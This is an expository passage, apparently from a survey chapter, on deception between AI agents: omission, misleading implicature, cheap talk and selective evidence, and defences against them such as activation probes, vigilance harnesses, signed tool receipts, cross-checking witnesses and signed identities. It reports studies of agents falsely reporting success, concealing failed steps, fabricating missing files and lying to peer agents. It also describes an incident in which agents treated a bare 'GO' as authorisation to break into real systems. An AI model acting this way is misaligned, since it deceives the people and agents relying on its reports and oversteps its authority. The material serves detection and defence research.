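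In *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026), Bian, Liang and colleagues studied a similar problem in video. They collected 29,480 clips from films and from games in which players hide their roles. They used the whole story or game to label how each speaker handled information, but the models saw only a clip of up to 12 seconds. In a clip from the film *Becky Sharp*, Becky tells Rawdon that she has something to sell, and only the wider story shows that she is deliberately withholding what it is. Bian and colleagues acknowledge that different hidden facts can produce similar clips.

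They then trained the model Qwen3-Omni on the labelled clips. Its F1 score improved on four of the six strategies, nearly doubling for fabrication and evasion, but fell from 32.0% to 25.7% for selective withholding. The trained model identified 90.6% of the full disclosures but only 16.3% of the withholding, and more than half of the clips it labelled as full disclosure were something else. These results would make sense if people who withhold a fact look much like people who have nothing to add, although Bian and colleagues don't report which labels the model confused. A shortage of examples can't fully explain the poor result for withholding, because the dataset has more clips of withholding than of fabrication.

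### Whether the sender's activations reveal withholding

The testing agent's activations may differ between the two situations even though its message is identical, because its context includes the three failures in only one of them. A company that runs the agent's model could look for that difference.

To show that the testing agent was hiding the failures, a probe would have to detect that the agent saw them as relevant and held them back. Finding the failures in its activations would not be enough, since every honest message leaves out nearly everything its sender knows. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a game in which the system prompt gives a model a secret bit, a 0 or a 1. A probe recovered the bit from the model's activations with an AUROC of 1.000, but the researchers warn that it may have been reading a retained copy of the prompt. A similar probe on the testing agent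 might show only that it had read about the failures.

Sometimes an agent leaves something out without deciding to, so there is no decision to detect. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes models that, when given a narrow task, leave out safety-critical signals they would otherwise report. An agent asked only about the date tests might not mention a serious failure in the tax tests for this reason.

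The lie probes from the previous section are mostly designed to detect statements the sender believes to be false, and the testing agent makes none. General research on deception has a similar bias. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026) found that about 64% of the reports it reviewed studied fabrication, and it calls for more work on omissions.

*AgentDecept* comes closest to a direct test. It counts an omission as concealment if the agent knew a material fact and left it out of a report that implied it was complete or should have included the fact. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add and remove songs on Spotify. It added the songs, abandoned the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility, marked the task complete and reported only the additions.

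Across nine models, the benchmark's judge classified 343 cases as falsification, 69 as concealment and 2 as equivocation. The judge was a language model, so it may have missed some omissions. However, it first extracted the agent's observations from the record, which should have helped for the same reason that listing facts helped with clinical notes.

The probe results provide almost no evidence about concealment, because 37 of the 39 deceptive runs in the test were falsifications and the other two have no separate score. Adding probes for concealment and equivocation lowered the number of runs caught at the 2% threshold from 21 to 14, probably because the combined detector needed stricter thresholds to keep false alarms down.

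The record that these probes replay through another model also includes the tool outputs the agent saw. A monitor with access to that record could list the important results and check whether the agent's report mentions them.

A more promising approach is to make the sender commit to an answer by inserting a question and a denial, as Hollinsworth and colleagues do for their probes. For the testing agent, the question could be "Have any tests failed since the morning run?" An agent that had seen the failures would know the denial was false, but one that had not rerun the tests would not. This would turn an omission into a possible lie, which existing probes are better suited to detect.

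The method depends on asking the right question. In a test where a hint had changed a model's answer, Hollinsworth and colleagues tried a vague question about "outside help" and a specific one about "the answer key". To ask a specific question about an omission, the questioner needs some idea of what is missing. A vague question, such as "Have you left out anything important?", lets the agent decide what counts as important, and it may sincerely say no.

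None of these studies tests whether a probe can detect the withholding itself. A good test would have the testing agent write the same sentence about the morning run in three situations:

- It has not run the tests again.
- It has seen the afternoon failures and thinks the question is only about the morning.
- It has seen the failures and leaves them out to get the parser merged.

A probe for withholding should flag only the third. The motive for withholding should not come from an instruction to conceal, because the probe could then succeed by detecting the instruction, as several collusion probes did.

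## Senders who depend on being read as cooperative

The testing agent says little about the morning run, and the coding agent fills in the gaps by assuming it had a good reason to be brief. A sender whose interests differ from the receiver's can count on that assumption, saying only true things and letting the receiver infer something false.

People also make such repairs without noticing. In *The Artful Dodger*, Rogers and Norton ran four studies of speakers who avoided a question by answering a different one. When the two questions were similar, listeners could miss the switch, and those who missed it didn't think less of the speaker. Rogers and Norton suggest that listeners are usually busy forming an opinion of the speaker, not checking whether the speaker has answered.

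Agents can fill in what an order leaves out, as they can with an answer. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) describes an episode from the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. One agent had reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on their shared message board, with a made-up six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as the authorisation it lacked and ran the code. "GO" doesn't specify who approved what, so the first agent must have filled that in.

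### What silence is worth

Silence is the thinnest message of all, and its value depends entirely on who is silent. Suppose that 20% of the coding agent's changes contain a defect. A cooperative testing agent reports a defect 95% of the time when there is one, and never reports one that isn't there. If it reports nothing, then

chance of a defect = (0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8) ≈ 1.2%

Now suppose that 30% of testing agents stay silent whatever they find. The chance that a randomly chosen one stays silent about a defect is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.335, so

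chance of a defect = (0.2 × 0.335) / (0.2 × 0.335 + 0.8) ≈ 7.7%

A receiver that still assumes cooperation will act as if the risk were 1.2%, less than a sixth of the true figure.

| Senders who always stay silent | Chance of a defect after silence |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2% |
| 10% | 3.5% |
| 30% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 11.6% |
| All | 20% |

Even a few such senders can change what the receiver should do. If merging a defect is 30 times as bad as opening the test log, the coding agent should open the log whenever the risk of a defect is above 1 in 30. One silent sender in ten is enough to raise the risk above that level.

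A single silence barely helps identify these senders, because cooperative agents are also silent on 81% of jobs. If 30% of senders always stay silent, one silence raises the probability that a given sender is one of them from 30% to only 35%. Ten silent jobs in a row raise it to 78%.

A careful concealer could avoid such a record by reporting a few harmless defects. *Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2023) models this kind of problem. In the model, a sender that wants the receiver to act wrongly sends the messages that a good sender would send if the facts were different. Even after infinitely many messages, receivers can disagree about what is true.

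### A misleading answer in court

*Strategic conversation* (Asher and Lascarides, 2013) begins with a cross-examination. A prosecutor asked a Mr Bronston whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he said no. The prosecutor then asked whether he had ever had one. Bronston answered, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." This was true, but he had also had an account of his own. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction for perjury, ruling that the answer was misleading but that the prosecutor should have asked a follow-up question.

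The Bronston case is awkward for Grice. Asher and Lascarides restate his principles as rules that hold unless there is evidence against them. One rule is that people believe what they say. Another, Strong Cooperativity, is that people adopt the conversational goals they recognise in each other. The prosecutor wants to know whether Bronston ever had an account. Under these rules, Bronston wants him to know too, so his reply must contain an answer. Since he mentions only the company, that answer must be no.

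But the prosecutor already believed that Bronston had held an account, so he could not assume that Bronston wanted him to know the truth. Without that assumption the derivation fails, and the remark about the company should have meant no more to him than "I'm six feet tall". Yet he understood it as a no, like nearly everyone else.

Asher and Lascarides conclude that the implicature comes from how the conversation fits together. A statement that follows a question and could answer it normally counts as an answer, whatever the speaker wants. They call a speaker "rhetorically cooperative" if he makes the moves that a fully cooperative speaker would make. A deceptive sender needs only this outward cooperation, and the agents in *Trilemma* that gave true but misleading reasons also showed it.

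A suspicious receiver may therefore understand the implicature and still doubt it. It can doubt that the implied claim is true, which is a matter of credibility, or that the sender has committed itself to the claim. Asher and Lascarides call an implicature safe if the receiver can reliably treat it as part of the public record. Bronston's was unsafe because he could plausibly reply that he never said he had no account. If he had answered "Only my company had an account", the implicature would have been false but safe, because he could not plausibly have denied meaning "no" even though he had not said it.

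### Testing whether an implicature is safe

To test for safety, Asher and Lascarides compare the reply with a plainer one that the speaker could have given. They model the exchange as a game in which the prosecutor doesn't know whether he faces a Bronston who likes to misdirect, with probability p, or one who doesn't. Treating the reply as a committed answer earns the prosecutor 2 points if Bronston is straightforward and costs him 2 if Bronston is misdirecting. Treating it as no answer earns nothing. The expected gain from treating it as an answer is

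2(1 − p) − 2p = 2 − 4p

so he should do so if p is below 0.5. Asher and Lascarides argue that p starts low, because people have social reasons to answer questions properly, especially in front of a jury.

They then add a plain "no" to the replies the prosecutor considers. A straightforward Bronston could have said it, while a misdirecting one would almost never do so. The fact that he didn't say it is therefore evidence of misdirection. Suppose p starts at 0.2, and a straightforward Bronston would say a plain "no" 90% of the time. Then

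revised p = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.71

and the expected gain falls from 1.2 to about −0.86. The prosecutor should stop treating the reply as an answer and ask again.

The result depends on that 90%. With the same starting point, the prosecutor should change his mind only if a straightforward Bronston would say a plain "no" more than 75% of the time. Asher and Lascarides set the revised probability above 0.5 because that matches intuition, rather than deriving it from the payoffs, although in their larger game a straightforward Bronston does equally well by saying "no", mentioning the company or refusing to answer. The idea still seems right, but applying it requires knowing how honest speakers usually phrase things.

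An operator of AI agents could check old messages to see how honest testing agents report that the latest version passed. If they nearly always write "Yes, the latest version passes", the coding agent should ask about the latest version when it gets a reply about this morning's run. If they often mention the time of the run instead, such a reply is much less suspicious.

When both sides want the same outcome, this extra test is unnecessary. For example, a customer asks for two opera tickets in the dress circle, and the clerk offers two together in the stalls. The clerk implies that the dress circle is unavailable, much as Bronston implied his "no". But both want to complete a sale, so the clerk gains nothing from being misunderstood.

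Asher and Lascarides prove that Gricean cooperativity, as they formalise it, is equivalent to an alignment of the speakers' preferences. A receiver that assumes cooperation is therefore assuming something about what the sender wants. Prompting an agent to be truthful, relevant and clear will not justify that assumption if the same prompt also rewards the agent for getting a parser merged.

The linguist Christopher Potts thinks they gave up on cooperation too quickly. In *Indirect answers and cooperation*, a reply to an earlier workshop version of their work, he argues that linguistic cooperation is essential even when people's goals outside the conversation conflict. Grice's example of two car menders who each plan to drive off without the other seems to support him. Bronston could mislead the prosecutor only by choosing words the prosecutor would take as an answer, which required a shared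 understanding of how answers work.

This disagreement is partly about what to call cooperation, since the later paper's "rhetorical cooperativity" covers much of what the earlier one describes. On both accounts, a sender can cooperate in how it uses language while working against the receiver. A fluent, responsive message is therefore weak evidence that sender and receiver share a goal.

### Telling flouting from deceit and mistake

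A receiver that knows a message is false still has to decide how to interpret it. ViewGen, a dialogue program from the 1990s, did this by keeping nested records of its own beliefs, the beliefs it attributed to the speaker, and the beliefs it thought the speaker attributed to ViewGen.

Suppose the coding agent works this way and knows that the parser is broken. The testing agent writes, "The parser is in great shape."

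| Interpretation | What the coding agent must believe about the testing agent |
|---|---|
| Mistake | It thinks the parser works |
| Deceit | It thinks the parser is broken |
| Flouting | It thinks the parser is broken, and it thinks the coding agent knows that it thinks so |

In the last row, the coding agent recognizes irony by ruling out a lie and a mistake. A liar has to expect the receiver to believe the lie. If the two agents have just discussed the crash, the testing agent can't expect that, and it can't be mistaken about the crash either. The coding agent should therefore conclude that the remark is ironic and work out what the testing agent meant by it.

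This separates the three cases neatly, but it rarely gives a receiver enough to act on. The coding agent would usually know only that the claim is false, not what the testing agent believed, so it couldn't tell deceit from mistake. The researchers who developed these rules admitted that their definition of deceit was too strict for all but the simplest cases, and they used it mainly to rule deceit out.

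Probes on the sender's activations might help with the first two rows. To separate deceit from flouting, a probe would also have to detect what the sender thinks the receiver knows. The lie probes described earlier do not try to do this. The rules also do not cover Bronston's kind of deception, because they start from a statement the receiver knows to be false.

### How much an interested sender can convey

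Communication can still be useful when the sender's and receiver's interests partly conflict. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed this in 1982 with a model of cheap talk, meaning messages that the receiver can't check and that don't themselves affect the sender's payoff.

In the simplest version, the sender knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Let it be the reliability of the date parser. The coding agent reads the testing agent's message and settles on an estimate. Its loss is the square of its error:

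receiver's loss = (estimate − truth)²

sender's loss = (estimate − truth − b)²

The sender's bias, b, is the amount by which it wants the estimate to be too high. If b is 0, the two agents want the same thing and the sender can report the exact figure. If b were 0.1 and the coding agent believed exact figures, the testing agent would add 0.1 to each. The coding agent would learn to subtract 0.1, the testing agent would start adding 0.2, and the figures would soon carry no information.

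A vague message can survive, because the sender can then exaggerate only by a whole category, which may overshoot what it wants. Suppose the testing agent writes "poor" when the truth is below some cut, x, and "good" when it is above. The coding agent's best estimates are the midpoints of the two ranges, x/2 and (1 + x)/2. A sender exactly at the cut must have no preference between the two words, so its ideal estimate, x + b, must lie halfway between those midpoints:

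x + b = (1 + 2x) / 4

x = 0.5 − 2b

With b = 0.1, the cut is at 0.3. The receiver estimates 0.15 after "poor" and 0.65 after "good". A sender at the cut wants the estimate to be 0.4, which is equally far from both.

Three categories won't work at this level of bias. Each range must be 4b, or 0.4, longer than the one below it, or the sender will have a reason to exaggerate at one of the cuts. Even if the lowest range had almost no length, the three would add up to at least 1.2, and the whole scale is only 1 long. At b = 0.25, the cut between two categories reaches 0, so "poor" covers nothing and the sender can convey no information.

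With a bias of 0.1, two words still cut the coding agent's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031, or by about 63%. An exact figure is uninformative between these two agents, so a trust score that penalises vague wording would reward a sender for switching from "good" to "0.74", even though the receiver would learn less.

Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) note in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* that people in experiments persistently share more information than such theories predict. Their results suggest that a simple preference for honesty isn't the main reason. When people told the truth strategically, it was usually also their best move, given what they expected their opponents to do.

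Even when the receiver can verify the evidence, the sender still chooses which evidence to show. Suppose the parser passes half of all possible tests. If the testing agent shows three results picked at random, all three will be passes 12.5% of the time. If it runs ten tests and shows the best three, it can show three passes about 95% of the time, and every result will be genuine. To judge the results, the coding agent needs to know how many tests the testing agent ran.

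*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of selection in an experiment, and the results fit the theory's main qualitative predictions. Colluding agents can exploit the same weakness. In *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), they steer another agent's beliefs using only true fragments of evidence.

### How people and language models discount such senders

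Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others, and that these mechanisms keep communication worthwhile.

One sign of this vigilance is that a weak argument can backfire. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, explain why this happens when listeners think a speaker is trying to persuade them. A persuader would choose the best evidence available, so weak evidence suggests there was nothing better. If the testing agent wants the parser merged, its mention of a morning run should make the coding agent less confident than before.

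*A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of listener in a mathematical model. Credulous listeners, who assumed that speakers meant to inform them, learned quickly from cooperative speakers but were easy to persuade. Vigilant listeners, who considered what else the speaker could have said, took longer but got closer to the truth, even when the speaker cared only about persuasion. The safety test for Bronston's reply also depends on comparing the message with the alternatives.

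Language models can judge advice better than their actions suggest. Robinson and colleagues had six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, carry out three kinds of task:

- finding a safe download among websites that carry real malware
- picking the best of four online listings, one of them a scam
- choosing which of four code changes fixes a security hole

A GPT-5 advisor knew the right answer and sent a suggestion at each step. Its hidden instruction was either to help or to mislead.

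Without advice, the models solved about 71% of the tasks on average. Good advice raised that by 19.9 percentage points, while bad advice lowered it by 40.6. The code task, which is closest to the payroll team's work, suffered least, with a drop of 25.8 points. Models that did well on their own were not reliably better at resisting. (There were only 24 tasks in all, four of them on websites, so the figures for a single model on a single task are rough.)

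Robinson and colleagues then asked the models to rate the advised action from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal). Bad advice averaged −0.47 and good advice 0.54. The models could mostly tell the two apart when asked, but did not make good use of this when they acted. Pradhan and Goley saw the same gap when models noticed impossible statistics in a separate review and then relied on them in a discussion.

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, separate good judgement from mere stubbornness. They had simulated users challenge seven models on questions that each model consistently got right or consistently got wrong. On the first kind the user pushed a wrong answer, and on the second the right one. If H is how often a model gives in to a user who is right, and F is how often it gives in to one who is wrong, then

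discrimination = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A model that gives in to 90% of right users and 50% of wrong ones scores 1.28. So does a model that gives in to 50% and 10%. The latter is more stubborn but no better at telling the users apart.

Two GPT-6 models scored between 1.5 and 1.8. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three small Ministral models stayed below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B, a much older model, gave in at least 96% of the time whether or not the user was right, so its discrimination was impossible to estimate reliably.

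More forceful wording added little, and it made the GPT-6 models slightly less likely to give in. Citing a textbook worked better. The user named the book but didn't report what it said, and the models couldn't look it up. Compared with plain disagreement, the citation made five of the seven models more likely to give in, and four became worse at telling correct users from mistaken ones. A sender that wants an agent to fill the gaps in its favour may therefore do better by citing a source the agent can't open than by insisting.

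### What suspicion costs

A receiver that stopped assuming cooperation would not be misled in these ways, but it would also lose the information that honest senders convey by leaving things unsaid. In the silence example, if every testing agent is cooperative, about 81 of every 100 jobs end in silence, and one of those 81 hides a defect. A coding agent that did not treat silence as evidence would open all 81 logs to find it. If 30% of testing agents were always silent, it would open about 13 logs for each defect it found.

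Robinson and colleagues tested two ways to make agents more suspicious. The first is a warning in the prompt that the advice may be helpful or manipulative. The second, which they call a vigilance harness, uses separate queries to the model to extract the advised action, rate it without showing the advisor's wording, and choose an action independently. If the two actions differ, the harness follows the one with the higher weight.

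The table shows how far each receiver ends up from its score without any advice, in percentage points, calculated from the reported averages.

| Receiver | After bad advice | After good advice |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | −40.6 | +19.9 |
| Warning | −22.5 | +4.3 |
| Harness | −4.2 | +2.7 |

On these figures, the harness loses 17.2 of the 19.9 points gained from good advice, so in practice it comes close to ignoring the advisor. Robinson and colleagues, however, write that it largely keeps the benefits of good advice.

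Its settings help to explain this. The agent's own choice gets a weight equal to its estimated ability, about 0.7 on average. The advisor's weight starts at 0.5, and after one piece of advice that the model rates at v, where v is above 0, it becomes

advisor's weight = 0.5 + 0.25v²

To overtake 0.7, v must be above 0.89. Good advice averaged 0.54, so in single-decision tasks the harness would usually keep the agent's own choice, even when it was wrong.

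If every failed task is equally bad, the harness beats having no defence only when more than about 32% of advice is malicious. The warning beats having no defence only above 46%, and it is never the best of the three options. But installing malware is much worse than missing a bargain, so the harness could be worth using with far fewer malicious advisors.

Basta and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they told models to change an answer only for reasons that held up on re-examination. When users claimed authority, the instruction cut the rate at which Llama gave in to wrong users from 97% to 11%, but it also cut the rate at which Llama accepted valid corrections from 99% to 38%. If both errors are equally bad, the instruction helps only when more than about 41% of challenges are wrong. GPT-6 Luna also changed its answers less often, but it got no better at telling valid challenges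 from wrong ones.

People lose good information this way too. *Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions* reports an experiment in which one player had better evidence than the other. The better-informed player began by suggesting the correct answer on 63% of trials. On 20% of those trials, the other player distrusted the suggestion and chose wrongly.

Distrust may even stop listeners from noticing an implicature. *Republicans and Democrats process the implied meanings of Trump and Harris differently* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which listeners were more likely to pick up a politician's implied meaning if they supported the same party. In the Bronston case, though, the prosecutor understood the implied "no" despite expecting a lie. Perhaps distrust stops listeners from noticing subtle implicatures but not obvious ones.

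A narrower rule may avoid much of this downside. In their second study, Basta and colleagues had the same seven models act as customer-support agents, allowed to change an account only after a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five never broke the rule under pressure, including Llama, which had abandoned nearly every correct answer when challenged. The rule restricted one action and set one condition for it, and didn't require the agent to be suspicious of everything else the user wrote. However, the smallest Ministral model made 58 unauthorised changes, 45 of them after a claim of authority.

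The coding agent could have a similar rule and merge only after the testing agent answers a plain yes to "Has the latest version passed every test?" It could still draw ordinary inferences from the testing agent's messages for other purposes. A dishonest testing agent can still answer yes, but it can no longer claim that it was only talking about the morning.

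## What checks outside the message can settle

Once the testing agent gives a plain yes, the coding agent can check it against the test log. Three other common external checks are looking up the claim, asking other witnesses, and verifying who sent the message.

| Check | What the receiver needs | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Look the claim up | A public source that covers it | Whether a general claim is true (Quality) |
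| Compare a report with logs or files | A record that the sender could not have written or edited | Whether the sender did what it reports (Quality) and whether it left out a result (Quantity) |
| Compare several witnesses | Witnesses with separate access to the facts | Whether a claim about an event is probably true (Quality), and sometimes what one witness left out (Quantity) |
| Authenticate the sender | A key or account that the receiver already trusts | Who sent the message, which no maxim covers |

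Relation and Manner are missing from the table because they rarely need an external check.

### Looking up the doubtful claims

Searching for every claim would be slow, so it makes sense to search only when a cheaper score is uncertain. A-Trust does this for factual accuracy, its weakest dimension. It accepts a message whose factual score is below a low threshold and rejects one whose score is above a high threshold. It sends everything in between to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model connected to Google Search. The expected cost per message is

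expected cost = internal cost + share referred × lookup cost

A-Trust's internal scoring takes 0.41 seconds per message. He, Dai and colleagues do not report how many messages they referred for lookup, how long a lookup took or how often it was right, so the other numbers in this example are invented. If a lookup takes 5 seconds and the rule refers 30% of messages, the average time per message is 0.41 + 0.3 × 5 = 1.91 seconds. Looking up every message without scoring it would take 5 seconds per message, so scoring first saves time unless the rule refers more than about 92% of messages.

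Now suppose that 50 of 1,000 messages contain a false claim, and that lookups are right 90% of the time.

| Factual score | False messages | True messages | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 620 | Accepts them all |
| Middle | 30 | 270 | Looks them up, and rejects 27 false and 27 true ones |
| High | 16 | 60 | Rejects them all |

The rule catches 43 of the 50 false messages and wrongly rejects 87 true ones. About 33% of its rejections are right, compared with 13% for A-Trust's single threshold at the same rate of false claims. But 60 of the 87 wrongly rejected messages were rejected for high scores, without a search. Searching for those too would add 0.38 seconds per message and lead the rule to accept 54 of the 60, but it would also let one or two more false messages through. If false claims are rare, it may be better to search even when a score is high than to reject the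 message outright.

No improvement in search would catch the four false messages with low scores. Search also can't settle a private claim, since no web page shows whether the payroll tests passed. A source may be wrong, or several pages may be copies of one report. *Epistemic Guard* (2026), a system that supervises agents' use of tools, therefore removes duplicates of syndicated text before an agent stores what it has read.

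A message may also cite a page that doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu (2026) tested a system that fetches every web address an agent cites. The system caught 78.4% of the fabricated addresses.

### Comparing a report with what happened

When an agent describes its own work, the natural way to check the description is to compare it with a record of that work. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave agents running on 11 models 200 tasks that they could not complete as asked, because a tool was broken or a file was missing or useless. Nobody told the agents to lie. The researchers call it deception when the final report indicates success but the record of the agent's actions shows failure, whatever the agent's motive.

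| Obstacle | What counted as deception | Average over 11 models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reader broken | Answering without reporting the failure | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| File doesn't contain the answer | Answering without reporting the gap | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| File unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | Using the other file without admitting it | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| No download tool | Not reporting the failed download | 72.0% | 30–97.5% |
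| File to download doesn't exist | Not reporting the failed download | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

In one case, an agent's own log contained the line "Dose found: None", and the agent then reported a specific dose of a drug.

In the two download tasks, agents also wrote the missing file themselves and passed it off as the real one, in 22% of cases when they had no download tool and in 45% when the file didn't exist. These rates exclude cases where the agent hinted, in the report or in the file, that the content was made up. A receiver that checked only for a file with the right name would have found one. The download tool's log would have been a better check, provided the agent couldn't write to it.

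In a test with three models, telling agents not to guess and to report problems cut deception rates by 33 to 48 percentage points but still left them between 25% and 50%. Requiring a fixed answer format seemed to increase deception, since dropping the requirement cut the same models' rates by 23 to 40 points. But multi-agent systems often need a fixed format so that one program can parse another's output.

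All of those models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones have the same problem. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 1,532 tasks. Each task had a neutral version and one with an added inducement, such as a deadline or a reward. The agents had access to the relevant facts, for example through an error message, so ignorance was unlikely to explain a false report.

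| Kind of task | Deception, neutral version | Deception, with an inducement |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the results | 9.8% | 51.3% |
| Coding | 9.7% | 37.3% |
| Long tasks in which the facts change | 31.3% | 87.0% |

Xu, Yu and colleagues suggest that coding had the lowest deception rate under inducement because tests can expose a false claim. That is plausible as an average, but Claude Sonnet 5 deceived more often in coding, in 68% of the coding tasks with an inducement and 36% of the tool tasks. Agents can also game the tests they can see, so the benchmark hides some checks from them, as the payroll team could.

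One inducement was an opportunity to deceive, such as a system that checks whether all attachments are present but otherwise accepts the agent's account. This opportunity increased deception in all nine models in the tool tasks. A superficial check may therefore do some harm if agents know how superficial it is.

### Records that the sender can't write

In many agent systems, the model only requests a tool call, and a separate program called the runtime carries it out. Basu has the runtime produce a receipt for each call, recording the tool's name, the time, the number of results, and digital fingerprints of the input and output. The runtime signs the receipt with a key that the model doesn't have. A second program then compares the agent's claims with the receipts. If the testing agent claimed a clean afternoon run, the receipt would show three failures. If it claimed a security scan that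 it never ran, there would be no receipt.

Basu tested this on 1,800 responses, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. The system caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 91.3% of false claims that a tool had found nothing, and 87.6% of wrong counts. Natural errors may be harder to catch than planted ones. According to the text, the signature protects the number of results, but the printed formula leaves that number out. With that formula, anyone who could edit a stored receipt could change the count without invalidating the signature, though comparing the receipt with the original output would reveal the change.

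A receipt is only as trustworthy as whoever signs it. If the testing agent belongs to another company, that company probably also controls the runtime. *CATP* (2026), which describes signed records of what an agent had permission to do, acknowledges that a receipt can't prove that the host was honest or acted in the stated order. *Notarized Agents* (2026) has the service that performed the action sign the record instead, so in the payroll example the test server would sign. But the service encrypts the record for the agent's owner, so the coding agent would still need that owner to share it.

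Even genuine receipts can mislead if some are missing. The testing agent could show the signed receipt for the morning run and withhold the one for the afternoon. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) therefore requires enough evidence for each claim and a list of records fixed in advance, so that a gap is visible. With the full list, the coding agent can check the reply for each important result, as the judges did with clinical notes. When the records support neither a yes nor a no, the right verdict is to abstain.

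### What one false witness does to a group

If there is no record, a receiver can ask other agents. *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tests how well groups combine what their members saw, using 120 short stories in which characters move an object from place to place. Five agents, all running on the same model, each see only some of the moves and must work out where the object ended up. Together they have enough information to do so.

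In each story, only two agents see the last move. Both tell the truth in the honest version, and one of them lies in the other version. Yan and colleagues ran every story both ways with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.5, which gave 360 honest runs and 360 with a liar. At least three of the other four agents chose the right place in 72.5% of the honest runs and 14.2% of the runs with a liar. About half of the groups that failed in the runs with a liar settled on the liar's answer, and the rest reached no agreement.

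About 85% of the final gap appeared before any discussion, as soon as the agents read each other's testimony. Three rounds of discussion then made the honest groups more accurate, but in the groups with a liar they mainly turned uncertainty into agreement on the wrong answer. The honest witness to the last move gave the right place throughout. The other three agents mentioned both witnesses about equally often, but they endorsed the liar's account in 70.7% of their statements and the honest witness's in only 25.4%.

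When two witnesses disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. The most damaging lie was an invented move after the last real one, probably because an honest witness can't easily rule out something that supposedly happened later. The least damaging lie was a false claim about when a private report had arrived.

Removing the liar afterwards didn't undo the harm. In a further test with GPT-5.5, one of the two key witnesses left before the discussion. The other four found the right place in 93 of 120 runs when it left without testifying, but in only 37 when it lied before leaving. A system that expels an agent with a bad record, as A-Trust does, should therefore also check other agents' messages for that agent's claims.

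Yan and colleagues also added three observers who had seen none of the moves. When the observers only read the finished discussion, a majority of them chose the right answer in 32 runs, compared with 31 for the participants, and the liar's answer in 18 runs, compared with 51. When they joined the discussion, they could add useful doubt but no new evidence. Wrong majorities in the whole group fell by 90%, but right ones became rarer too.

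### Why agreement can mean very little

Suppose three checkers are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority is wrong

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, and the second and third checkers add nothing.

Copies of one model are close to the second case. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) measured this on tasks such as deciding whether evidence supports a claim. When the same model judged a case repeatedly, the median correlation between its errors was 1.00, and a vote among three answers was barely better than a single answer.

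Different models can also make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), however, finds that panels of separately trained models can be better at choosing correct answers than a model trained to grade reasoning. Its explanation depends on the models making different errors.

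Agents with quite different models may still share a source. If a release agent, a documentation agent and a manager all tell the coding agent that the tests passed, and all three heard it from the testing agent, the coding agent has only one source for the claim. It should ask the three agents how they know. Opening the log is better, and the result should replace the group's answer instead of counting as one more vote. *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (2026) takes this approach in its experiment, where a program reads the source record and enters its value directly, without asking a model to agree.

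### What a signed identity proves

Google released the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol in 2025 so that agents built by different companies can work together. According to A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents*, the messages carry no identity information, and identity is handled by the web connection instead. The requesting agent should check the other server's certificate, and it sends its own credentials with its request. Red Hat (2025) notes that agents obtain those credentials outside the protocol.

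The protocol's basic identity check would stop a stranger from posing as the payroll program's owner by changing a display name, but it identifies only the agent at the other end of the connection. If the release agent forwards a message from the testing agent, the check shows that the release agent sent it but doesn't show who wrote it.

Agents also publish an Agent Card, a file that lists an agent's address, abilities and login requirements. An operator can sign the card. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the signing software first puts the card into a standard form with fixed order and spacing, so that formatting differences don't affect the signature check. The client then fetches the matching public key and verifies the signature. The documentation of AG2, a framework for building agents, says this lets a client detect an altered or swapped card, even if the card came through a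 registry. The client still has to decide whose keys to trust, and a valid signature doesn't show that the agent has the abilities listed on the card.

The same limit applies to signed statements in general. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2023), a draft web standard for digital credentials, warns that verifiability "does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein." If the testing agent signed "The full test suite passed this morning", the signature would prove that someone with its key had approved those exact words, but it would not reveal the afternoon failures.

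Signatures on individual messages would still help with some of the attacks described earlier.

| Attack | Would a signature from the sender expose it? |
|---|---|
| Message replaced in transit (Agent-in-the-Middle) | Yes, if the attacker doesn't have the sender's key |
| Errors inserted into a finished message (AutoInject) | Only if the sender signs before the errors go in |
| Sabotaged role description (AutoTransform) | No, the real agent signs its own faulty work |
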